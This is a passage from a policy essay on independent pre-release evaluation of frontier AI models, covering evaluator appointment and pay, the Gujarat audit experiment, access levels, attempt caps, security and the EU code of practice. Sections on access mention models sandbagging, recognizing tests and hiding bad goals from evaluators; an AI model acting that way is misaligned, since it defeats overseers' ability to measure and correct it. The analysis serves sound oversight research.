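Trials with people are the hardest to assign. Drug companies run their own trials, and an AI developer could do the same if it filed a plan first and gave an outsider all the raw data. But a trial would usually be too slow and expensive for anyone to repeat before release, so having an outsider run it the first time is safer.

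Only a government can run the tests that need classified knowledge. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported in May that CAISI would test the three companies' models in classified environments before their release. According to The Decoder, developers also give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards. But very few people can check the work. The developer may learn that its model failed without learning exactly why, and the public may see only a conclusion. The government also has its own plans for the industry, and Nextgov notes that the parties renegotiated earlier voluntary agreements to support the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A second reviewer with a security clearance, from outside the testing agency, could catch some mistakes. The Pentagon's test director is a partial precedent, since Congress can read the director's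 classified reports.

All of this assumes that developers are still much better than outsiders at testing their own models. In the calculation, an outsider who catches 50% of dangerous models does better than the skilled evaluator only if that evaluator hides more than about 47% of its alarms. If better access let the outsider catch 80%, that threshold would fall to about 11%. METR's "employee-like access" at Anthropic may show whether outsiders can become that good. If they can, they should take over more of the capability tests on finished models, and the developer's tests would matter mainly for finding faults early.

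Experience with a particular developer should count as well. If an outsider reruns a developer's tests for several years and never finds a missing alarm, it could rerun fewer of them. If it finds that the developer deliberately withheld a result, it can no longer rely on that developer's records, and someone other than the developer should run more of the tests. If the outsider loses staff or access, the gate should require a wider safety margin or a later release until the outsider can do its job again. Its tests should not automatically go back to the developer, because anyone who wanted a weaker gate could then get one by cutting the outsider's resources, as Hegseth cut those of the test director's office.

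## Choosing, paying and removing the evaluator

An outside evaluator has to be able to report bad news without risking replacement by the developer. Otherwise, it has a reason to soften its findings, or to take the work only on terms that make unwelcome findings unlikely.

### Four ways to appoint an evaluator

A developer can hire its own auditor, as companies hire accountants. A government can license private bodies, as several US bills propose, and require each developer to use one. A public authority can assign evaluators to developers and pay them from a common fund. Or government staff can run the tests themselves.

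| Arrangement | Who can dismiss the evaluator | What the evaluator loses by giving bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | The developer, by ending the contract or not renewing it | Later fees from this developer, and perhaps from others who want a lenient auditor |
| Licensed private body | The developer, if it may switch to another licensed body; the government, by withdrawing the license | Later fees, though hiding bad news puts the license at risk |
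| Evaluator assigned and paid from a common fund | The authority that assigns it | Little income, but perhaps the developer's cooperation |
| Government staff | Their superiors, who can also cut the budget | Political support, the developer's cooperation where access is voluntary, perhaps a later job in industry |

When a developer chooses its evaluator, the fees it pays can outweigh heavy penalties for dishonesty. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If an unfavorable report makes the developer 30 percentage points more likely to go elsewhere, that report costs the evaluator $3 million on average. If an authority rechecks one report in five and always detects dishonesty, the penalty would have to exceed $15 million for honesty to pay better, even though the whole contract is worth only $10 million.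 Many evaluators care about more than money, but it may still be easier to remove the financial incentive for dishonesty than to deter it with penalties.

Credit ratings, which tell investors how likely a borrower is to repay, provide some evidence. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, where one agency charged the companies it rated and the other charged investors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is the pattern one would expect if fees influenced the ratings, but it is not proof, because companies that bring an agency a lot of business may differ from others in ways that also affect their ratings.

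### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues found much stronger evidence in a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to file a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The scheme had several safeguards on paper. Every audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified the teams every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false readings could lose its certificate.

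Hardly anyone trusted the audits. The researchers estimated that a proper audit, with three visits and a set of laboratory tests, would cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample. Plants reported paying about $480 on average, and both auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

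The sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool at a flat rate of about $900 per plant, enough for a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck, but the visits were unannounced.
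- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per plant, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at some of these plants too, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

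Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The auditors rarely reported very low pollution. For fine particles from boilers, they reported 73% of readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. In the rechecks, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit, so some dishonesty remained. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors replacing worse ones can't explain the improvement.

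About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The size of the effect depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

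The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. A better-paid auditor who faces no rechecks can still take bribes. Rechecks do little if a plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize the bonus separately.

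Gujarat's old system failed even though its auditors were qualified, could serve a client only for a limited time and risked losing their certificates. A licensing scheme for AI evaluators with only those protections could fail in the same way.

### Would it work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries, and AI differs from pollution in several important ways. Gujarat had 34 audit firms available in the second year of the study, but only one or two outside groups may be able to test some dangerous capabilities well. Random selection among all evaluators might also send a cyber specialist to judge a biology trial. An authority could instead choose the specialists itself and rotate them where it has more than one. But the developer could then guess which evaluator was coming, and the authority could hardly threaten to drop a poor evaluator it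 couldn't replace.

Rechecking an AI evaluation is also harder than rechecking a factory's pollution, where both teams measure the same chemical at the same outlet with the same method. Two honest teams testing an AI model can get very different scores because one is better at eliciting the model's abilities. A higher score on the recheck shows that the first team missed an ability, but not whether that team was dishonest or less skilled. If both scores are low, both teams may have missed the same ability.

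Paying for agreement, as the Gujarat bonus did, would therefore encourage evaluators to use the same standard prompts and miss the same dangerous abilities. A better bonus would reward an evaluator for demonstrating a dangerous ability that others had missed. Another team can usually repeat a real demonstration, which would limit false alarms. The bonus would not help with looser judgments, such as whether a model's advice is as good as a leading expert's, because an evaluator could exaggerate to earn it.

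The Gujarat plants also had reason to fear an honest report. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of them had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a punishment. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, which probably explains why the dirtiest plants improved most. An honest report on an AI model may change much less if the developer is free to ignore it.

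Gujarat's auditors had been inventing numbers. There is no comparable evidence of fraud among AI evaluators, who are more likely to accept a narrow scope, stop testing early or choose gentler wording. A reform would have less to fix, and its effect would be harder to measure.

The experiment also did not test whether the scheme could withstand political pressure. The researchers drew the lots, and the money came from a pool raised for the study. Nobody has shown that a government could run such a scheme for decades without an official pressuring the people who make the assignments, and the Pentagon's cuts to its test director's office are a reason to worry that this would happen. Still, there seems to be no better evidence on choosing and paying evaluators, and the experiment's results count heavily against letting developers choose. The temptation to please a client may be even greater in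 AI, where a single client can provide much of an evaluator's income.

### The White House accord

The main US commitment on outside auditors lets developers choose their own auditors. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, along with outside assessments and a review by an independent board committee. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce these promises. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes them as voluntary.

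The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed that by December 31 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how and when they would introduce the technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

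Each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to check. An auditor hired in December may well help write the January standards and then judge whether the company meets them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this kind of conflict, in which a firm reviews controls it helped design. She also notes that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

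Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so stricter rules might bring her business, but she is right about the gap. Another industry commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible audit market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. This undercutting had happened in Gujarat, where a typical audit sold for less than it cost to do properly. Anyone judging the accord could start by comparing the price of each audit with the cost of the tests it was supposed to include.

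Desai wants auditors to have minimum qualifications, disclose conflicts of interest, publish their methods and have their work independently reviewed. Independent review looks the most promising, because Gujarat's auditors were qualified and still lied. Reviewers would have to repeat some of the work without warning, since a reviewer who read only the finished reports in Gujarat would probably have found nothing wrong.

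The scope of the audits is also unclear. The September commitments concern a company's controls over its models. The December statement mentions an auditor who will "monitor model safety", which could mean anything from reading policies to testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. None of the announced dates depends on the release of a model, so the accord does not require a model to pass an audit before release.

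Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path toward self-regulation but acknowledges that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Duball reports that Congress was at an impasse and the President opposed legislation, so the realistic alternative that autumn may have been no national commitment. A company that takes the accord seriously can also easily improve on it by letting the independent board committee choose the auditor and requiring that committee's approval to dismiss the auditor.

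### Private verifiers or government testers?

If Congress makes outside evaluation compulsory, it will have to decide who employs the evaluators. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who helped develop the licensing model, argues for private bodies in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She argues that paying CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to run the tests would not be enough, because adequate tests don't exist yet. Nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a model safe, and the answer will change as models improve. She expects licensing to draw investment and talent into a field that now depends on a few small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

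In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of an OpenAI proposal, Khan (2026) favours government testers over private ones. Khan argues that private testing would require building an industry from nothing to assess only about five frontier developers, whereas government testers could be both faster and more independent. Khan accepts that the government lacks access to the models, the latest methods and the developers' own talent, but thinks it could acquire them.

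Both would recruit from the same small group of experts, so neither plan would be quick. But five customers also make a poor market. If three verifiers shared them, each would have one or two, and a verifier that lost one would lose at least half of its frontier work. Hadfield expects verifiers to serve a voluntary market as well, checking for problems such as unreliable business software or chatbots that harm teenagers. That income would make them less dependent on the big developers, but the work would do little to prepare them to judge whether a model can help design a pathogen.

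Private bodies aren't bound by civil service salaries, so they can compete better with developers for staff. But if the money comes from fees negotiated with developers, paying staff well makes a verifier more dependent on keeping its clients. Paying verifiers from a common fund avoids this. In Gujarat, the central pool paid auditors nearly twice what plants had been paying, and more volunteered than the researchers could use. Khan and Desai both point out that expensive assessments could keep small companies out of the market. A fund that charged developers according to their revenue would largely solve that problem.

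Capture is a danger for either kind of evaluator. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop its methods with the companies whose models it evaluates. Khan warns that an agency free to rewrite its standards is always exposed to pressure from those who know the technology best, who in AI are nearly always developers. She suggests that the agency consult the public and explain its reasons whenever it changes binding rules. Private verifiers would still be affected, because in the scheme Hadfield supports, CAISI and other agencies would decide how much risk is acceptable. If developers persuaded CAISI to set a weak standard, even honest verifiers would have to apply it.

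Political pressure is a better argument against relying on government testers alone, since it can loosen or tighten oversight. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government see new models early. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the order cut the voluntary review period to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier version, which Politico called a victory for the industry. At about the same time, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch, citing national security. Anthropic denied that the technique in question was dangerous and said the government had shown it almost none of the evidence. Hadfield doesn't take a side in the dispute but argues that it shows the country needs a neutral judge.

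Secrecy makes such suspicions harder to settle. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the President that September to publish the framework for these government reviews. Some test material has to stay secret, but if the rules are secret too, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats a company it dislikes as fairly as one it favors. Private verifiers are somewhat better protected from politicians, though a government that can withdraw their licenses can still threaten them.

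Government staff have to run the tests that need classified knowledge. For the rest, private evaluators whom an authority assigns and pays from a common fund seem better than government staff or evaluators hired by developers. No developer could dismiss them, and no official could silence all of them by reorganizing a single office. The authority would be the weak point, so it would need published rules for assigning evaluators and an income that a hostile administration couldn't easily cut, such as a fee that the law requires developers to pay.

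### Other ways to depend on a developer

Paying evaluators from a fund means they don't depend on developers for fees, but an AI evaluator can still depend on developers in ways that a pollution auditor doesn't. It needs large amounts of computing and constant access to the latest models for its own research. AI companies let METR use their models for free, and an evaluator that has built its research around free access could find it harder to give up than a fee. The fund could buy this access at the normal price, so that the evaluator doesn't rely on a favor from developers.

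Donations can also bias an evaluator. A donor who owns shares in an AI company may prefer reassuring reports, and one who gives because of fears about AI may prefer alarming ones. Banning both kinds of donor would be impractical, since few people without strong views pay for this work. Publishing the names of large donors, and having more than one evaluator test the most important models, would at least let readers allow for the bias.

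Staff also move between evaluators and developers. Someone who has worked at a developer knows where to look for weaknesses, so an evaluator that refused to hire such people would be less competent. But they may still own shares in the company or be judging their friends' work. A staff member who hopes for a job at the developer has a more serious conflict, because the reward would come later and nobody has to mention it. Rules could require staff to sell their shares, bar them from evaluating models they helped build, and stop them from joining a developer for about a year after judging its models. Much longer bans might drive good people out of evaluation.

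Working closely with a developer may itself bias an evaluator. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Audit firms in Gujarat reported more honestly under the new rules, which suggests that better incentives can overcome much of this bias. But those auditors visited a plant for about three days a year, whereas METR's team at Anthropic is to have "employee-like access". Such a team will probably find out far more than a visitor would, so the sensible precaution is to keep the access but rotate the team's members and have colleagues who work outside the developer review the conclusions.

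An evaluator's dependence on future access is the hardest to remove. Hadfield writes that the independent groups survive on whatever access they can negotiate, and even an evaluator that takes no money may soften a report to keep access to the next model. Random assignment doesn't help if a developer can refuse to let the evaluator in. Even in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a plant for not filing an audit, about 30% of the plants in the study filed none in a given year, some because they had shut down or said the rule didn't apply to them. An authority that assigns AI evaluators would need the power to make developers admit them. A developer should be able to object to a particular evaluator, for example one that also works for a competitor, but the authority should rule on the objection and choose any replacement.

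## What the evaluator must be able to see and do

An authority that can make developers let an evaluator test a model must also decide how much access the evaluator gets. This could range from a customer's account to a full view of the model's internal workings.

### Seven kinds of access

The simplest kind of access is the query, in which the evaluator types a request and reads the answer. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can query a model only after release are testing a product whose safeguards hide some of its ability. Limits on use may also leave them with too few answers for reliable statistics. Queries before release let an outsider look for abilities the developer never tested, which might otherwise be assumed absent. But nobody can try every request, and the results depend heavily on the evaluator's skill at prompting.

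An evaluator who can test a version of the model without safety refusals won't mistake a refusal for inability. OpenAI has let outside testers in cybersecurity and biosafety use its models with and without safeguards.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but customers often see only a summary. An evaluator who can read the original has a better chance of telling whether a model failed because it lacked the knowledge, deliberately did badly (known as sandbagging) or ran into a broken tool. OpenAI gave several outside organizations this access and reported that it helped them identify sandbagging.

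Further training can reveal abilities that a model seemed to lack. This matters most when other people will be able to train the model too. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to find out whether a malicious user could train it past the company's "High" threshold. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI's guidelines limited METR to recommending changes that the company could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

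The deepest access is to the model's internals, which include its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each answer). Internal access helps an evaluator avoid trusting good behavior that would disappear under other conditions. Charnock and colleagues report that researchers who worked directly on the internals of openly available models have uncovered harmful behavior that ordinary prompting missed.

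An evaluator who can see the developer's own test records is less likely to trust a low score from a test that went wrong. Full transcripts can reveal problems that a summary usually can't, such as software faults, refusals or testers who gave up early. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such an assurance could be true even if both organizations had missed the same ability.

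Interviews with staff help when the records are accurate but incomplete. A transcript shows what the testers did, but not what they decided against trying or which result worried them. The FAA might have learned about Boeing's alarming simulator result if it had questioned the right employees. The evaluator should therefore choose whom to interview. METR's interview with one employee about Claude Mythos 5.1 was very unlikely to reveal disagreements inside Anthropic.

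### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort most of these kinds of access, though not staff interviews, into three levels. At level 1 (black-box access), the evaluator sees what goes into the model and what comes out. Level 2 (grey-box access) opens part of the model to the evaluator, and level 3 (white-box access) opens all of it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
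| The model | Queries before release, versions from partway through training, helpful-only versions, raw reasoning, the ability to switch safety filters off | Further training on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, the probability it gives each word, the filters' responses | Activations and other internals, freer forms of further training, the filters themselves |
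| Information | Dangerous topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, its safeguards, brief statements about the developer's own tests | Detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods, and the model's settings and tool connections | Full test reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, the exact settings of the filters |
| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days |
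| When the authors would use it | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk | A significant jump in capability | A step change in capability, a release decision that depends on the results, or tools that can keep white-box access private |

A release gate by definition makes the decision depend on the results, so the last row, read literally, puts nearly every model behind a gate at level 3. This is probably not the intended reading, since the paper calls level 3 experimental and level 2 "clearly within reach" for companies today.

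The paper's case for reserving full test reports and transcripts for level 3 is less convincing. Its concern is that transcripts might contain hazardous details, such as facts about a particular pathogen or ways around a safeguard. But reading the developer's records is one of the best ways to find warnings that the developer has suppressed, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals. It would make more sense to give evaluators the records at every level and restrict the most dangerous pages to those with strong security. The paper's framework permits this, because a company can give deep access of one kind and shallow access of another.

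In practice, evaluators often got less than level 1. When the paper appeared in January 2026, outside evaluators typically had black-box access for days rather than weeks, and often could not verify what the developer told them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the paper, there was no known case of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed model, whose weights the company keeps to itself.

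Governments got somewhat better access when they tested safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its US counterpart several versions of their safety filters and details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. The paper relies on public information, so it may have missed private arrangements. Access has also improved since. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

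### What a cap on attempts can hide

A model can fail at a task once and succeed the next time, because it picks its words partly at random. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a model that succeeds 5% of the time, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
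| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

Suppose a developer allows an outside evaluator 200 runs, which the evaluator splits evenly among 20 tasks, ten runs each. The model can do only one of the tasks, breaking into a well-defended network, and succeeds 5% of the time. There is a 60% chance that the evaluator sees ten failures on that task and reports that the model can't do it. A criminal who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of getting in. The cap on runs led to a false clearance, even though the evaluator followed its plan and the developer told no lies.

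The evaluator would need 59 attempts at each task, or 1,180 runs in all, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. That is nearly six times the cap. For an ability that works 1% of the time, the evaluator would need 299 attempts per task. Ten failures in a row are weak evidence even against a much stronger ability, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

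The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of AI companies, notes that some published results on chemical, biological and nuclear risks count success within five attempts. Five attempts are better than one, but would still usually miss an ability that works 5% of the time.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but they often aren't. A model that lacks a crucial fact may fail a thousand times for the same reason, and the evaluator would do better to change the prompt or add a tool than to keep repeating the test. Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can recognize success. A hacker can tell when an exploit works, but a novice with 50 sets of laboratory instructions may not know which one is right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing produces at least one correct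 answer in ten attempts 94% of the time, so a single success doesn't show that the model knows the answer.

The number of attempts an evaluator makes should therefore depend on how many a real attacker could afford and check. Deeper access can reduce the number needed. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees the probability a model gives each word can estimate its performance more precisely from fewer samples. This probably helps most with short answers. The evaluator may still have to run a long hacking task many times, so its computing budget can matter as much as its legal rights.

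### Apollo's case for looking inside

Models may behave differently when they recognize a test. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that this makes black-box testing unreliable for finding deception and other behavior that could lead to people losing control of an AI system.

Reading a model's reasoning helps, but Apollo doubts that it is enough. Anthropic found signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognized tests in the model's written reasoning at a rate of 0.8%, and unstated signs inside the model at a rate of 6.5%. Apollo argues that safety training may teach a model to hide a bad goal without removing it, and that such training suppresses evidence in the model's activations less easily than evidence in its writing.

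At a minimum, Apollo wants evaluators to see the model's raw reasoning and activations, to be able to train it further, and to have access to all the relevant tools and to versions with fewer safeguards. If a company has a method for making its model less aware that it is being tested, Apollo wants outsiders to get an equivalent. It also proposes, as a general rule, that outside evaluators get access equivalent to whatever the company's own testers used. A company could give less only if it showed that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative worked as well.

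Apollo tests models for the leading companies and would benefit from better access. The argument for that access is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Activations may provide evidence that nothing else can about whether a model hides its aims. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help an undergraduate make a pathogen would probably learn more from a helpful-only version and a well-run trial with people.

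The parity rule needs no list of techniques, which would soon be out of date, and it requires the developer to justify any exception. But a developer with poor internal tests would owe outsiders only poor access, and one that didn't want to share a technique could stop using it. An authority should therefore also set a minimum level of access, and require parity above it.

### The security objection

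Developers have good reason to worry about letting outsiders this far in. Hurel and two coauthors at RUSI, a British defense think tank, consulted 39 experts for a paper that Google supported. In it, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate how much each kind of access adds to each kind of security risk. Part of their matrix looks like this (a dash means that the authors gave no rating):

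| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Internals, to read | High | – | Medium | High |
| Internals, to change | Medium | High | High | Medium |

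They consider the power to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, since someone with it could remove safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. Queries and test results are the least risky, but not harmless. With enough queries, a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after the work ends make every kind of access more dangerous.

Charnock and colleagues add that a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan an attack, and that one who works for several developers may accidentally pass secrets between them. The model itself can also cause problems during testing. After incidents in outside cyber tests of its models, OpenAI announced a review of how it handles evaluators' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and of the rules for isolating, monitoring and stopping tests.

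The RUSI matrix helps an authority match protections to risks, but it can't settle how large the risks are. It calls its ratings indicative and acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of its real examples don't involve evaluators, such as the case of an employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing Google's AI secrets. The closest example is Meta's LLaMA, whose complete weights appeared on a file-sharing network soon after Meta sent the model to approved researchers in 2023. This leak is a strong argument against handing out copies, but a much weaker one against letting researchers work on a copy that stays with the developer.

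Evaluators can do the most sensitive work on the developer's premises, under escort and in rooms where they can read documents but not remove them. The developer can screen the evaluator's staff and give each person only the access needed for a particular job, through an account that expires automatically. For remote work, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the evaluator send instructions through a restricted connection. The RUSI paper also recommends secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that shield data while it is in use, and environments that let nothing out. Evaluators can try further training on a separate copy, which removes most of the risk of damaging the version customers get.

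Charnock and colleagues warn that these measures take up the time of experienced staff, and that some of the newer privacy tools are still too slow or awkward for routine use at scale. The measures also make it easier for the developer to watch the evaluator. A RUSI paper recommends logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing patterns in their queries, which could catch a thief but could also show the developer what is in the private tests. To avoid this, the developer could record only who connected and how much data left the system, while someone independent keeps the contents of the sessions.

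*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) points to EU audits of very large online platforms as a precedent for deep access. Auditors there can see source code and all the data they need. The comparison is helpful but not exact, because someone who steals a model's weights can use the model immediately. For most of the access in levels 1 and 2, the security objection seems to be a reason to pay for protection rather than to refuse access. The objection is stronger for white-box access to the most dangerous models. That access should probably start on the developer's premises with a few vetted people.

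### The European terms

The European Union has written down more of these terms than most. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the most capable models, those that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's safety chapter in full. The code is voluntary. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcing these rules in August 2026, including by requesting access to models.

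A company that signs the code must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to its own staff. It must give them adequate resources:

- access to the model, including, as appropriate, its reasoning, its activations and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and past test results;
- enough time, for which the code gives at least 20 business days as an example that suits most tests;
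- enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineering help to find software faults or refusals that lower the scores.

The tests must also match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model. A cap of ten attempts would probably not meet this standard if a criminal could make 50. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, good security, and an agreement to protect any confidential information they require. The company must not store or analyze their test inputs and outputs without permission. After release, it must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

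Phrases such as "as appropriate" give the company a lot of discretion. Charnock and colleagues read the code as requiring at least level 1, including the 20 days, but acknowledge that other readings are possible. A developer that offered ten days, the time METR had with Mythos 5.1, could reply that the code mentions 20 only as an example.

The code has two exceptions. A company does not need outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the code appeared. The new model must score no higher than the older one on light tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must have no other reason to expect more risk. A company's flagship model will rarely qualify, because it usually scores higher than its predecessor. But for other models, the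 company's own quick tests can determine whether outside evaluators are needed.

The other exception applies when a company looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and can't appoint any. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it rewards a company for offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The EU's AI Office, which receives the company's explanation, should ask who applied and why each applicant wasn't appointed.

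The company must also tell the AI Office what access it gave the evaluators, or arrange for them to report it themselves. It is better for the evaluators to report it, since they know what they asked for and didn't get. The company's report has to include at least five random samples from each relevant test. If a software fault had ruined one run in ten, five samples would miss it 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should whenever a low score is the main reason for clearing a model.

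### Checking that the released model is the one tested

All this access is of little use if the developer releases a different version from the one tested. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during the weeks of testing that the evaluators' version no longer resembles the final one. The production Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV) similarly differed from its prototypes.

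The developer can start by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if even one number in it changes. On release day the evaluator, or an inspector on the developer's premises, computes the fingerprint of the version going to customers and compares the two, without anyone having to take the weights away.

Matching fingerprints are not enough, because the same weights can become more capable with new tools or more computing time per task, and less safe with weaker filters. The evaluator should therefore report the tools, filters, standing instructions and computing limits used in its tests. The European code lists further training, additional tools and more computing among the changes that may call for a new assessment. If a deliberate change undermines the company's case that the risk is acceptable, the company must complete a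 full reassessment before customers get the new version.

The helpful-only version needs a separate check because its weights normally differ from those of the release version, so their fingerprints won't match. An evaluator can give both versions the same difficult tasks, chosen to be harmless so that neither version refuses them. If the helpful-only version solves 60 out of 200 and the release version solves 90, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the earlier capability tests may have used a weaker model. The evaluator can repeat the tasks after release through an ordinary customer account, ideally without telling the developer which account it is using.

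## When testing starts, how long it lasts and who can extend it

An evaluator with full access to the right model can still miss a dangerous ability if it has only a few days to test. The developer usually sets the launch date, so it also decides how long outside tests can last and can cut them short without refusing anything the evaluator asks for.

### How a launch date shortens a test

The simplest way to shorten testing is to deliver the model late. If the model arrives ten days before launch, the evaluator has ten days, minus the time it spends getting accounts and tools to work. The developer may not intend this, for example if training overran but the launch date didn't change.

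A developer can also deliver an unfinished version on time, but its low scores are weak evidence of how the final one will score. If the developer replaces the model halfway through testing, the evaluator has to choose between finishing its tests on a version nobody will use and starting again with half the time left.

Publicly announcing a release date puts pressure on the evaluator. If a company has told customers that a model will be released on Tuesday, an evaluator that asks the Friday before for two more weeks of testing is asking for an expensive and embarrassing postponement. The evaluator will feel that it needs strong evidence to justify the request, but evaluators mostly want more time when the evidence is unclear.

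Governments can also cause models to reach testers late. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until it had taken steps to secure US systems, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Unless the companies also postponed their launches, the British testers would lose as much time as the delay lasted.

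Evaluators have often had little time to test models. Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1.

### What more days can rule out

Suppose an evaluator can complete ten long runs of a hacking task each day. In three days it completes 30 runs, and the model fails every time. Thirty failures don't prove that the model never succeeds, but they put a limit on its true success rate, p. Setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, at 5% gives the highest rate that the evaluator can't exclude at 95% confidence:

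p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

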